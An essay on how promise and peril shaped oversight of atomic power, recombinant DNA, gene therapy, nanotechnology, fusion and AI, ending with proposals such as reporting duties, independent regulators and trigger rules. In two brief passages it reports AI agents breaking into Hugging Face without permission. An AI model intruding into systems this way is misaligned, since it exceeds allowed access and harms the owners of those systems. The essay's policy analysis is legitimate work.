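*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on tasks closer to ordinary work. These were real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, such as design and data analysis. An agent's score is the share of projects on which its result was at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent in October 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 per cent, which still meant failing on most projects. Two other leading models scored about 21 per cent, so much of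 the gain came from a single model.

One of Todd's mistakes may help explain why such a rise was hard to foresee. Todd had not fully appreciated that, on the curve these tests tend to follow, a rise from 2 per cent to 4 represents about as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20, not from 10 to 12. Going from 2.5 per cent to 41.3 takes about four doublings. Somebody who saw the index at 5 per cent, after the first doubling, might well have concluded that AI was useless for paid work, even though only three doublings remained. Todd also admits to having assumed a rate between the faster progress since 2024 and the slower progress before it, when the faster rate continued.

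A few people did expect too much. AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, described AI automating its own research and becoming superintelligent during 2027. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who had co-written the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on its numerical predictions was running at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. They later raised the figure to about 75 per cent. The scenario, which many readers had dismissed as science fiction, was therefore too fast, but it was closer to the truth than the superforecasters' predictions.

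### Jobs, productivity and profit

Forecasts of AI's economic effects have a different record. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on employment or national income by now, and they were right. The people who promised a quick transformation did badly. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks twelve of the most prominent public predictions. Of the five it had settled by August 2026, only one had come true, the prediction that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four that failed included Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete and one by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The successful prediction was about mathematics and these two failures were about work, though five is a small sample and the site counts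 a prediction that comes true late as a miss.

A gain in ability can lead to a much smaller gain in finished products. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent but releases of finished software by only 30 per cent. Somebody still has to decide what to build, check it and persuade people to use it. Across the American economy, output per hour was 2.1 per cent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before, a rate the Bureau of Labor Statistics put at the low end of the range over the past two years.

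The evidence on jobs is less settled. *1m+ missing jobs* (Axios, November 2026) reported that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. The researchers who produced the figure suggest AI as a possible cause, but the comparison cannot separate AI's effect from that of other possible causes, such as higher interest rates or a surge of hiring just after the pandemic.

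Revenue has beaten most forecasts. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and Todd counts $100 billion by July. But this doesn't mean the companies are profitable, because they are spending huge sums on computers. Investors seem unsure what to think. Fortune reported that Anthropic's shares, listed in November, fell below the offer price within a week but were about 45 per cent above it by 4 December.

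*Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (Herrera, 2026) separates finance, infrastructure, capability and productivity, which can each move at their own speed. Finance pays for infrastructure, infrastructure makes capability possible, and capability may or may not lead to productivity. The paper presents no data, but its framework fits the events of 2026 well. It also suggests that governments could promise too much if they treat test scores as forecasts of growth. They could also neglect security if they take flat productivity as a sign of weak AI, even though agents did not need to be profitable to break into Hugging Face.

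### "Deep hype", "normal technology" and the danger of disbelief

In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) criticises the promises made about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system that can do any intellectual task a person can. Unlike ordinary hype, which promises something soon and fades when it fails to arrive, "deep hype" promises to transform civilisation at some undefined time, so nobody can show that it has failed. This vagueness helps promoters, who can redefine the goal after a setback, and venture capitalists, who make money by betting on companies long before they earn a profit. Belsunces Gonçalves also argues that presenting AGI as inevitable, and as something only its builders understand, makes regulation by elected governments look obsolete.

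Developments in 2026 undermine part of this account. Belsunces Gonçalves wrote that AGI lacked technical feasibility, but AI has since met many specific, dated targets early, and these were not promises that nobody could check. The political argument also groups together people who wanted very different things. The claim is that libertarians and longtermists (who give great moral weight to the far future) promote AGI and are hostile to democratic regulation. Yet the Future of Life Institute, whose letter drew on several writers associated with longtermism, asked governments for a moratorium and new regulators. The account fits the largest promises better. Claims that AI will end disease or make everyone rich still have no date or agreed measure, and they still help companies argue that rules would deprive the world of too much.

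The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a more moderate view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI, like electricity or the internet, may change society profoundly, but over decades, because organisations, laws and habits adapt slowly, particularly where mistakes are dangerous. They expect people to remain in control, and they recommend making society resilient to accidents and misuse instead of restricting who may develop powerful models. In a conversation published as Princeton CITP's *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, Narayanan and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell discuss one reason change is slow, which is that models lack the context people take for granted. For example, a chatbot asked to go first at rock-paper-scissors lost every round and attributed its losses to its opponent's ability to read robot minds.

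The economic evidence supports Narayanan and Kapoor, since national productivity hardly changed even though capabilities rose faster than almost anyone expected. But they also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events, and that prediction is now in doubt. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best humans, now thinks they are close. He cites a finding that AI agents are statistically indistinguishable from skilled forecasters on one standard test. The prediction has not quite failed, because this finding shows AI matching people rather than outperforming them. The security incidents are a more serious problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Slow adoption protects society only if a technology spreads through organisations choosing to use it,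 and the agents got into Hugging Face without its permission.

Other people think disbelief is the greater danger. The newsletter Understanding AI describes the gap between conference-goers who expect superhuman AI soon and sceptics who consider AI practically useless. The sceptics' view is now untenable, and those who worry about disbelief argue that milder versions of it also do harm. Governments need years to hire experts, write standards and negotiate treaties. If AI's abilities double several times in a year, an official who waits for proof may have very little time to act, and the harm from missing a real danger could be much harder to repair than the harm from an unnecessary delay. Most forecasters failed to predict the progress of 2025 and 2026, which makes this argument considerably stronger.

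The rise in capabilities does not establish the worst forecasts. Alfred Nordmann complained that warnings about nanotechnology left out the "if". His complaint also applies to warnings about superintelligence, though the "if" has become harder to dismiss. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that if progress continued at 65 per cent of the pace in AI 2027, the transition from automated programming to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. They expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay it further, unless AI sped up the research. The EU's postponed duties for high-risk systems begin in the same period, but legislators wrote them for software that screens job applicants and borrowers.

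## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table lists 20 changes in oversight across seven fields. "Direction" shows whether people expected great benefit (promise) or great harm (peril). The last column gives the main influence on each change, which could be expectations, past harm, or evidence about the hazard. "Mixed" means the record does not separate two or more causes.

| Case | Expectation | Direction | Change in oversight | Main influence |
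|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic power, 1957 | Private reactors soon, or a catastrophe | Both | Federal accident cover and public hearings | Expectations |
| Atomic power, 1967 | Large reactors would be cheap | Promise | Weaker draft rule on containment | Expectations |
| Atomic power, 1974 | Reactors would replace scarce oil | Promise | Separate safety regulator | Other: oil embargo, distrust of the AEC |
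| Recombinant DNA, 1976 | Altered bacteria might spread disease | Peril | Strict NIH guidelines | Expectations |
| Recombinant DNA, 1978–82 | New medicines were coming | Promise | Looser guidelines | Hazard evidence |
| Gene therapy, 1995–97 | Cures were close | Promise | RAC lost its power to approve trials | Mixed |
| Gene therapy, 2000 | Trials might hide more dangers | Peril | RAC discussion before patients enrol | Harm |
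| Gene therapy, 2019 | The field had matured | Promise | End of the RAC's trial reviews | Hazard evidence |
| Biotechnology advice, 2025 | None in particular | None | Closure of NExTRAC | Other: change of government |
| Genome, 2008 | Insurers and employers would misuse genetic data | Peril | Law against genetic discrimination | Expectations |
| Genetic tests, 2025 | Tests would transform medicine | Promise | Loss of the FDA's rule on laboratory tests | Other: court ruling |
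| Nanotechnology, 2003 | A trillion-dollar industry, or grey goo | Both | Law ordering studies but giving no new powers | Expectations |
| Nanomaterials, 2008 | A trillion-dollar industry, or toxic particles | Both | Voluntary reporting | Mixed |
| Nanomaterials, 2017 | Toxic particles | Peril | Compulsory reporting | Hazard evidence |
| Fusion, 2023–24 | Power plants by the early 2030s | Promise | Lighter rules than for fission | Mixed |
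| AI, US and Britain, 2023 | AI might escape human control | Peril | Reporting order and testing institutes | Mixed |
| AI, US, 2025 | Great wealth, and a race with China | Promise | End of the reporting order | Expectations |
| AI, California, 2025 | AI might cause serious accidents | Peril | Published safety plans and incident reports | Hazard evidence |
| AI, EU, 2026 | Europe might miss the boom | Promise | Later start for high-risk duties | Mixed |
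| AI, EU, 2026 | More fake nude images | Peril | Ban on systems that make them | Harm |

Expectations were the main influence on six of the 20 changes, hazard evidence on four and actual harm on two. Another five had mixed influences, so expectations account for between six and 11 changes, depending on how those five are divided.

All seven changes associated with a peril made oversight stricter, and eight of the nine associated with a promise made it lighter, the exception being the creation of a separate nuclear regulator. This pattern is partly circular, because officials who want to loosen a rule naturally talk about benefits. The count also includes the court ruling on genetic tests, which was based on the wording of a statute, not on the promise of genetics.

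### Four mechanisms

People who blame hype for bad oversight usually have one of four mechanisms in mind. For each mechanism, the next table sorts the seven fields by whether their history supports it. A field counts as mixed if some of its history supports the mechanism and some counts against it.

| Proposed mechanism | For | Mixed | Against | No test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promoters shape the rules while promise is high | Atomic power, nanotechnology, AI | Gene therapy, genome, fusion | Recombinant DNA | None |
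| A distant peril displaces a nearer hazard | Genome | Atomic power | Recombinant DNA, nanotechnology, AI | Gene therapy, fusion |
| Governments choose voluntary measures to protect a young industry | Nanotechnology | Recombinant DNA, AI | Atomic power, gene therapy, genome, fusion | None |
| Governments withdraw oversight when attention falls or officials call a field mature | Gene therapy | Nanotechnology | Atomic power, recombinant DNA, genome, AI | Fusion |

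The evidence is strongest for promoters' influence on safety rules. In atomic power the promoter and the regulator were the same agency, and in nanotechnology they overlapped. According to the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, an American research programme, Steffen Foss Hansen of the Technical University of Denmark and colleagues complained in 2008 that many of the government bodies promoting nanotechnology also regulated it. *Settling into the midstream?* (Bosso, 2016) describes how one promoter, the office that coordinates the US nanotechnology programme, responded when a journalist accused federal agencies in 2010 of neglecting the dangers of nanoparticles. The office replied that an "essentially theoretical risk" should be balanced against economic growth and jobs. Supporters of synthetic pesticides had made much the same argument in 1947. Weighing risks against benefits in this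 way tends to favour promoters, because a technology's benefits are usually visible at once, while its harms may take decades to detect.

Recombinant DNA is the clearest counterexample, since the scientists with the most to gain from the technique asked for restrictions on their own work. Fusion is a partial counterexample, because although companies helped shape the rules, even an impartial regulator would probably have chosen lighter rules than for fission given the lower hazard, though perhaps not for the largest plants.

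The history of nanotechnology suggests that warnings about a distant peril can draw attention to nearer hazards, although it is usually cited as an example of the opposite. In *Regulating Nanotechnology Via Analogy, Pt. 1*, the historian McCray (2013) finds that few if any American policymakers were concerned about nanotechnology's environmental effects when the national programme began in 2000. Of the $464 million the government allocated to nanotechnology in 2001, less than 1 per cent went to the Environmental Protection Agency. By 2003 officials could no longer ignore the subject. McCray credits Bill Joy's essay, Michael Crichton's novel and the ETC Group's campaign, which warned of machines that did not exist. Concern then shifted from those machines to real materials.

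The scientists at Asilomar discussed laboratory accidents with recombinant DNA but set aside weapons and the alteration of human genes, so the immediate hazard displaced the distant ones. In AI, European legislators were writing rules for recruitment and credit software in the same year that company leaders warned of extinction. The genome case fits the displacement mechanism better, since Congress banned a rarely documented form of discrimination but left the accuracy of many tests unregulated. However, the laboratories' opposition alone could explain that neglect. In atomic power, regulators prepared for a large pipe to break, but the accident at Three Mile Island began with a stuck valve. The more dramatic failure overshadowed the duller one, though both were dangers of the same machine.

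Governments have often protected young industries, but usually through generous binding rules rather than voluntary measures. They limited reactor owners' liability and gave fusion companies a lighter kind of licence. The fusion companies themselves wanted binding rules.

Governments that relied on voluntary measures often lacked the power to do anything else. Bosso reviewed nearly 90 papers on the governance of nanotechnology published between 2003 and 2013. The later ones increasingly recommended industry codes, certification by outside bodies and voluntary standards. Bosso attributes this partly to resignation, since their authors saw little chance of reforming the old statutes and knew that agencies were short of money. The EPA probably chose a voluntary scheme as much because the law was weak as because it wanted to protect the industry. The NIH had no authority over drug companies,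 and the bills that could have granted it failed, partly because the agency's DNA guidelines were already working, according to *Innovation in biosafety oversight*. In AI, the promises that companies made in 2023 were voluntary, but within months a presidential order made some reporting compulsory.

Only gene therapy clearly fits the idea that governments withdraw oversight once attention falls or a field seems mature. Even there, the claim that the field was mature had much better support in 2019 than in 1996. Finch and Gostin accept that gene therapy research is no longer novel, but its applications keep changing, so a particular use can still be immature in a mature field.

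Elsewhere, oversight tended to continue after excitement faded. Utilities ordered few reactors after 1974, yet the NRC survived an effort to dismantle it in the early 1980s, as Wellock and Boyle recount. By 1982 the RAC had less to do because laboratory work with recombinant DNA had proved generally safe, according to *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing*, but officials had the committee review gene therapy instead of closing it. The genome project's ethics budget kept growing for two decades after the celebrations of 2000. In atomic power and AI, governments cut back on safety when hopes were high. The AEC took money from safety tests during the rush to build reactors, and the United States revoked its AI reporting order during an investment boom.

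### Other explanations

Accidents explain only part of how oversight changed. Jesse Gelsinger's death led directly to new rules, but Three Mile Island came four years after Congress had separated nuclear regulation from promotion. People also credit accidents with changes that had already begun. Hansen and Tickner point out in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that American utilities were giving up on nuclear plants well before 1979. Of 191 plants they had announced, ordered or begun to build, utilities had delayed 57 by a year or more by September 1974. Fourteen months later, they had deferred 122 and cancelled nine. The main reasons were inflation, borrowing costs and slower growth in electricity demand.

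Governments have also acted without an accident. Issues in Science and Technology's *Nanolessons for Revamping Government Oversight of Technology* noted that nobody had documented harm specifically due to a nanomaterial, but evidence of possible harm was growing. Bosso concluded in 2016 that Congress was unlikely to reform the system fundamentally without a perceived crisis. Congress amended the chemicals law that same year, although no nanomaterial had caused a disaster.

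Lobbying is hard to separate from expectations, because the promise of a technology gives lobbyists their best argument. The two are easier to separate in the case of genetic tests, because laboratories would have objected to the cost of regulation even if nobody had exaggerated the benefits of genetics.

Party politics made a large difference in 2025, when a new American administration revoked the AI order and closed NExTRAC. It also helps explain why the laws on nanomaterials were so old. Congress passed most of the main American environmental statutes between 1969 and 1976, when, in Bosso's account, Republican presidents and a Democratic Congress were competing for voters who had begun to worry about pollution. Decades of stalemate followed. But many of the changes had support from both parties, including the 2008 law on genetic discrimination and the light rules for fusion.

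Courts can reshape oversight with little regard for the public mood. In 1991 a federal appeals court overturned most of the EPA's ban on asbestos because the agency had not shown that it chose the "least burdensome" control. McCray (2013), in *Regulating Nanotechnology Via Analogy, Pt. 2*, sees this as a sign that the chemicals law was weak. If the agency could not ban asbestos after decades of evidence, it had little hope of restricting a new material whose dangers were uncertain. The ruling came nine years before the US nanotechnology programme began, so excitement about nanotechnology cannot have caused this weakness.

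Better knowledge of the risks best explains why the rules on recombinant DNA were relaxed. Wolt and Wolf give this explanation, and the specialists' findings did come before the change. But scientific bodies also pushed for it. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes coordinated efforts by the NIH and the European Molecular Biology Organization, a scientists' association, to relax the American guidelines. The revised version of December 1978 suggested that people who wanted special precautions should have to justify them. The evidence supported weaker containment for the K-12 strain of *E. coli*, but it could not settle who should bear the burden of proof for less familiar organisms. Placing it on those who wanted precautions was a choice that suited the researchers.

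### How common are false alarms?

If false alarms are common, governments should be slow to act on warnings. In a study for the European Environment Agency (EEA), an EU body, Hansen and Tickner tried to find out how common they are. The agency had already asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that turned out to be unnecessary, but received none it considered suitable. So Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts at universities, companies, campaign groups and think tanks. They collected 88 cases that somebody had called false alarms or overregulation.

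They counted a case as genuine only if it met two conditions. The authorities must have acted on a suspected risk, and later evidence must have given at least "high confidence", meaning 67 per cent or more, that the activity did not pose it. To judge the evidence, they looked first at recent reviews by international bodies, then at reviews by national agencies, and then at journal articles. They sorted the 88 cases as follows:

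| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The evidence was still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| The risk was real | 28 |
| Nobody had regulated the activity | 11 |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| The dispute was over trading one risk for another | 6 |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 |

Three of the four genuine false alarms concerned American warnings about saccharin, reluctance to allow food irradiation, and a crop disease that did less damage than officials expected. The fourth was swine flu. In early 1976 a new strain infected 12 soldiers at a base in New Jersey, one of whom died. It resembled the 1918 pandemic virus, and President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people received the vaccine, but the epidemic never came. Officials stopped the programme in December after reports linked the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By then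 there had been 107 cases and six deaths. Hansen and Tickner still doubt that the decision to vaccinate was an overreaction, given what scientists knew and how many people might have died. If they are right, hype did not cause this false alarm.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that "fear of false positives is misplaced". One objection is that they and their publisher favoured precaution from the start. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, a chapter in the same volume, blames much of the opposition to precaution on "vested interests" and on scientists who are too attached to conventional ideas. Hansen had also urged stronger oversight of nanotechnology. This preference for precaution matters because sorting the cases required so much judgement, as Hansen and Tickner admit, though it does not make their results wrong.

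Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, makes a more specific criticism of an earlier version of the study, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). According to Cox, its criteria could classify a risk as real when nobody had demonstrated any harm. For example, he says Hansen and colleagues treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values, and assumed that children swallowed contaminated soil when judging the danger from dioxin. Such criteria could hide false alarms among the 28 "real" risks.

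The uncertain cases are a bigger problem for the conclusion. If all 32 turned out to be false alarms that regulators had acted on, the total would rise from four to 36, or 41 per cent of the list. The study's standard also makes it hard for a case to leave the uncertain group, because scientists can rarely show that something is harmless. At that time, the World Health Organization's cancer agency had classified only one substance as probably not carcinogenic.

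The 88 cases are also a list of complaints, not a sample of regulations, so four out of 88 estimates how often critics could prove a complaint, not how often precautionary rules are mistaken. The definition excludes excessive responses to small but real risks, and the list omits recombinant DNA, although the NIH's early rules for E. coli K-12 arguably meet both conditions. The study gives good reason to distrust lists of supposed false alarms, but it does not establish that false alarms are rare.

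### Choosing a past case to win an argument

People also compare technologies for political purposes. *Take a Little Risk?*, by McCray and Eardley-Pryor, describes how both supporters and opponents of nanotechnology could "mobilize" examples from earlier controversies over nuclear power, the pesticide DDT, recombinant DNA, asbestos and genetically modified organisms to influence the public and policymakers.

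Speakers chose examples according to how they defined nanotechnology, and each example suggested a different kind of rule. People who thought of it as a set of new materials compared carbon nanotubes to asbestos, which implied toxicity tests and protection for workers. Some who thought of it as an invisible global danger compared it to radioactive fallout. At a congressional hearing in 2003, Representative David Wu cited the 1963 treaty on nuclear tests, which he called "nothing but a ban on experimentation". Others saw nanotechnology as a set of laboratory techniques, like recombinant DNA. Entrepreneurs liked this comparison because recombinant DNA research was subject to NIH guidelines, which applied to research the agency funded, rather than to laws that bound everyone.

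The comparison with genetically modified crops was especially popular. At the same hearing, the chemist Vicki Colvin warned that a technology could go from "wow" to "yuck" and then to "bankrupt". Bosso finds that many experts concluded that they should educate the public before it turned against them. McCray considers this poor history, because genetic engineering had critics from the start and large agricultural companies prospered despite them. Opponents of regulation used biotechnology too. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Resist Over-Caution on Nanotechnology and other Frontier Sciences* argued against precaution partly by comparing fears about nanotechnology to earlier fears about biotechnology.

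McCray recommends using several analogies instead of relying on one. In *From Bio to Nano*, Kearnes, Grove-White and colleagues think a direct comparison between genetically modified crops and nanotechnology is "probably of limited value", so they asked people who had worked on British policy for these crops how it had gone wrong. The EU had set up its system for assessing the crops before there were any products. Each crop went through a separate assessment, and the former chair of the British advisory committee recalled asking who would add up the effects if farmers planted many of them. The assessments also left out people's concerns about corporate control of food. These findings suggest specific mistakes that officials can look for, though they do not predict what will happen to nanotechnology.

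The same caution applies to the seven fields compared here. Advocates of an independent AI regulator will cite atomic power, and advocates of flexible guidelines written by experts will cite recombinant DNA. Both can describe their example accurately and still mislead by leaving out the others. The comparison with recombinant DNA also obscures a difference in power, because the NIH could withhold grants from anyone who broke its guidelines and no AI agency has comparable power over the largest developers.

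### What seven fields can show

Seven fields is a very small sample. The influence of promoters is the best supported of the four mechanisms, but the evidence on it was clear in only four fields, and three of those supported it. If each of the four results were decided by a coin toss, at least three would be in favour 31 per cent of the time. Classifying one field differently could also change the result.

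The fields are also connected. The RAC oversaw both recombinant DNA and gene therapy, and the NRC, which inherited the AEC's work, is writing the rules for fusion. Officials also copied or reacted to earlier cases. The nanotechnology programme, for example, borrowed the idea of ethics research from the genome project. Of the 20 changes, 17 were entirely American, so they reflect a country where courts often overturn rules and Congress seldom updates its statutes. Some other countries required reporting on nanomaterials earlier. *Public Policy on the Technological Frontier* named Canada as the one government that already did so when the United States and Britain had tried only voluntary schemes.

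Hindsight influenced the choice of fields, because people remember technologies that attracted a lot of attention. A technology that arrived quietly and received sensible rules, or quietly did harm, would have been left out. Including medicines would have given accidents more weight, since the birth defects caused by the sedative thalidomide led to much stricter drug laws in the 1960s. Hindsight also affects judgements about cause and effect, because knowing that a patient died or that a danger proved imaginary changes how people read the earlier warnings.

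Nobody can observe what would have happened to the same technology under different expectations. The closest test is to compare countries that dealt with the same hazard differently. Comparing France's compulsory register of nanomaterials with Britain's voluntary scheme provides good evidence that compulsory reporting produces more information. It does not show why Britain chose a voluntary scheme, or whether officials would have chosen differently without the promise of a trillion-dollar industry.

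## Which arrangements hold when expectations are wrong in either direction

Officials rarely learn whether a forecast was inflated until after they have acted on it. They can still choose arrangements that work fairly well either way, imposing little burden if a danger never appears and protecting people if it appears sooner than expected. Some proposals build knowledge and institutions in advance, while others specify now what must happen if a danger appears later.

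### Preparing for several futures

David Guston, a political scientist at Arizona State University, developed the idea of anticipatory governance in connection with American nanotechnology policy. *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014) defines it as a broad capacity across society to manage new technologies "while such management is still possible". It combines foresight, which means thinking through several plausible futures, with engagement, which means discussing them with the public, and integration, which means raising social questions in the laboratory during research. Anticipation in this sense differs from prediction, as when a town trains firefighters without being able to predict which house will burn. Nerlich (2014) explores this distinction in *Anticipation and prediction*.

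The university's nanotechnology centre put this into practice. Guston (2011), in *Anticipatory Governance*, lists its tasks as studying the technology's social effects, training scholars, holding discussions with the public and business leaders, and working with laboratories to make researchers more reflective. For AI, governments could fund exercises to prepare for both a stall and a sudden advance, and place outside researchers with the teams that train models.

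The main weakness is that being able to respond does not oblige anyone to do so. The United States had centres and public discussions on nanotechnology by the mid-2000s, but the EPA did not make manufacturers report their materials until 2017. Foresight can also narrow people's thinking. In an editorial in *Science & Technology Studies*, Aykut and colleagues warn that producing expert knowledge about the future can reduce its "inherent openness". Officials who have rehearsed only the escape of a superintelligent machine, for instance, may be unprepared for large job losses.

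Andrew Maynard and Sean Dudley drew lessons for AI from nanotechnology in a 2023 article for The Conversation. In the early 2000s Maynard helped lead the US government's work on nanotechnology's risks, which felt like "playing whack-a-mole" because each solution seemed to bring a new problem. Maynard and Dudley credited the field's later success partly to the wide range of people who took part, many of whom knew little about nanotechnology. They thought AI policymakers were not consulting a similar range of people, since the White House mostly consulted company heads and Senate hearings favoured technical experts. They recommended engaging early and often with people who understand a technology's consequences, even if they don't understand how it works.

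Nanotechnology supports this advice less well than other cases do. Computer chips would probably have kept shrinking without any public dialogue, and the dialogue did not produce the safety data that regulators lacked. The stronger cases are the British xenotransplantation committee, which lacked neurologists, and Asilomar, which had too few specialists in infectious disease. An AI committee of machine-learning researchers would have a similar gap if it had to judge risks to hospitals or water systems. But people who run hospitals cannot measure how well a model can hack, so oversight needs technical testing as well as broad engagement.

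### Rules that officials expect to change

*The tentative governance of emerging science and technology* (Kuhlmann, Stegmaier and Konrad, 2019) describes a more provisional way of making rules. Tentative governance creates "spaces for probing and learning" instead of fixing definitive targets, in the words of a University of Twente summary. According to *Governing with ambivalence*, Congress's requirement that nanotechnology programmes integrate social concerns into research is one example, because policymakers adopted it as a deliberate experiment.

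An AI agency working this way might license a risky use for a trial period, study the results and revise the conditions. OpenAI has endorsed a similar approach in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, urging governments to establish safeguards now and strengthen them "as capabilities evolve".

The NIH's recombinant DNA guidelines, which officials amended about every three months as evidence came in, show how well revisable rules can work. However, such rules are also easy to weaken, and companies have more time and money than most citizens to press for changes. An experimental scheme also needs a fallback, and the EPA had no binding rule ready when its voluntary scheme for nanomaterials failed. Kuhlmann and colleagues accept that tentative methods often have to be combined with definitive ones, and that the right balance is hard to find.

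### Compulsory reports and expiry dates

A reporting duty is a good candidate for the definitive part. The law could require AI developers to tell a public authority about large training runs, safety test results, serious incidents and the models they use internally. These reports would show officials which developers and models to examine if AI advances quickly, and would mean some unnecessary paperwork if it disappoints. France's compulsory register of nanomaterials collected far more information than Britain's voluntary scheme.

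A duty to report does not guarantee that anyone reports. Gene therapy researchers had largely ignored theirs before Jesse Gelsinger died. A company that must disclose bad test results has a reason to run fewer tests, so the rule has to specify which tests to run. The agency also needs staff who can understand the results.

Legislators can also require officials to review a rule by a certain date, or add a sunset clause that ends the rule on that date unless legislators renew it. Either would help if a rule written for the AI models of 2026 made no sense by 2029. But if nobody acts, only the rule awaiting review stays in force. Congress failed for three decades to agree on a law about genetic tests, so an American AI law with a sunset clause might well expire because of deadlock.

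A deadline for reviewing rules also doesn't improve the evidence. When Congress renewed its insurance scheme for nuclear accidents in 1965, the AEC held back its alarming new estimates. Reviews of AI rules would need evidence from someone other than the developers or an agency that promotes their industry.

### Independent regulators and protected experts

A regulator is independent of efforts to promote an industry if its mission and budget do not depend on that industry's growth. For AI, such an agency could inspect laboratories, choose the tests and stop a release or a training run. The American and British governments set up their testing institutes inside departments that also promote the industry, and neither began with the power to block a model. Even Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concludes that it is probably best for third parties to decide which developers must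 argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

An independent regulator can still lack the knowledge it needs, as the NRC did when it failed to connect the malfunctions that preceded Three Mile Island. The problem may be worse in AI, where companies employ many of the leading experts and hold most of the evidence. Legislators can also push an independent agency back towards promoting the technology it regulates, as Congress did slightly to the NRC with the ADVANCE Act.

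For now, outside reviewers depend on the companies' consent, whereas a regulator with legal powers would not have to negotiate for evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report under terms that let the company veto publication, though Anthropic did not use the veto or redact anything. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, a later METR study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research, was based on much better access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers found most informative because it might help competitors. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, although companies do supply access to their models.

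Standing expert bodies with protected budgets are meant to keep working when expectations rise or fall. The genome project's ethics programme received a reserved share of the project's budget and kept its funding for decades, whereas the government closed NExTRAC in 2025. For AI, a legislature could guarantee a public testing laboratory several years of funding, including money for computing power.

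Protected funding does not bring authority. The ethics researchers had such funding but could not restrain the genome project. Funding set as a fixed share of a research programme's budget also shrinks when the programme does, even though the programme's products may still be in use. Revenue from a levy on AI products in use would follow exposure to the hazard more closely, but the levy might give the laboratory it funds a reason to want the industry to grow.

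### If a model can do this, then the company must do that

A trigger rule postpones a costly duty until a stated, measurable condition is met. AI companies have written such rules, often called if-then commitments, for themselves. For example, if tests show that a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, the company must have certain protections in place before releasing it. People who disagree about how close the danger is can still agree on such a rule, because it requires the protections in time if the danger is close and doesn't make the company pay for them if it isn't.

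The condition has to be specific. The NRC's instruction to its staff to report much more hazardous fusion machines is vague, so staff have to judge which machines to report.

These figures are illustrative and do not estimate the risk from AI. Suppose a technology has a probability *p* of causing harm that costs 100, and strict controls cost 10 and prevent all of it. With no controls, the expected cost is 100*p*, so strict controls are cheaper than doing nothing only when *p* is above 0.1.

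A third choice is a trigger rule. Monitoring costs 1 whatever happens. If the danger appears, the controls cost another 10, and a share *m* of the harm occurs before they take effect. The expected cost is therefore 1 + *p*(10 + 100*m*), which comes to 1 + 30*p* with good monitoring (*m* = 0.2) and 1 + 90*p* with poor monitoring (*m* = 0.8).

| Probability of harm | No controls | Strict controls | Trigger rule, *m* = 0.2 | Trigger rule, *m* = 0.8 |
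|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 10 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 10 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| 0.10 | 10 | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 25 | 10 | 8.5 | 23.5 |
| 0.50 | 50 | 10 | 16 | 46 |

A trigger rule can withstand swings in forecasts only if somebody measures the danger in time. With good monitoring, it is the cheapest choice when *p* is between about 0.014 and 0.3. If forecasters say 5 per cent one year and 25 per cent the next, officials who could choose only between strict controls and none would have to reverse their policy, but officials with a trigger rule could keep it. With poor monitoring, at *m* = 0.8, the trigger rule is never the cheapest, and ties with the other two only when *p* is exactly 0.1.

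The example leaves out false triggers, which would narrow the range of probabilities in which the trigger rule is cheapest. If the rule also imposed controls in 30 per cent of the cases where no danger existed, at *m* = 0.2 it would be cheapest only between about 0.055 and 0.22. A larger harm shifts the range to lower probabilities. If the harm cost 10,000 instead of 100, with no false triggers, strict controls would be cheaper than the trigger rule at any probability above about 0.0045, because missing even a fifth of such a harm would be so expensive.

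### The thresholds now in force

Companies mostly base their thresholds on what a model can do, while laws mostly base theirs on how much computing went into training it. The table gives the main examples.

| Rule | Condition | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | A model reaches a High level of dangerous capability | Safeguards before release |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | A model reaches the highest level | Safeguards during development as well |
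| Anthropic, weapons | A model significantly helps people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons | Protections against misuse and theft |
| Anthropic, automated research | Models could replace all its researchers, or AI doubles the pace of progress | Closer monitoring of AI development, security research and outside review |
| EU AI Act | Training used more than 10^25 operations | Risk assessment, security and incident reports |
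| California law | Training used more than 10^26 operations | Incident reports, plus published safety plans from firms with revenue above $500 million |

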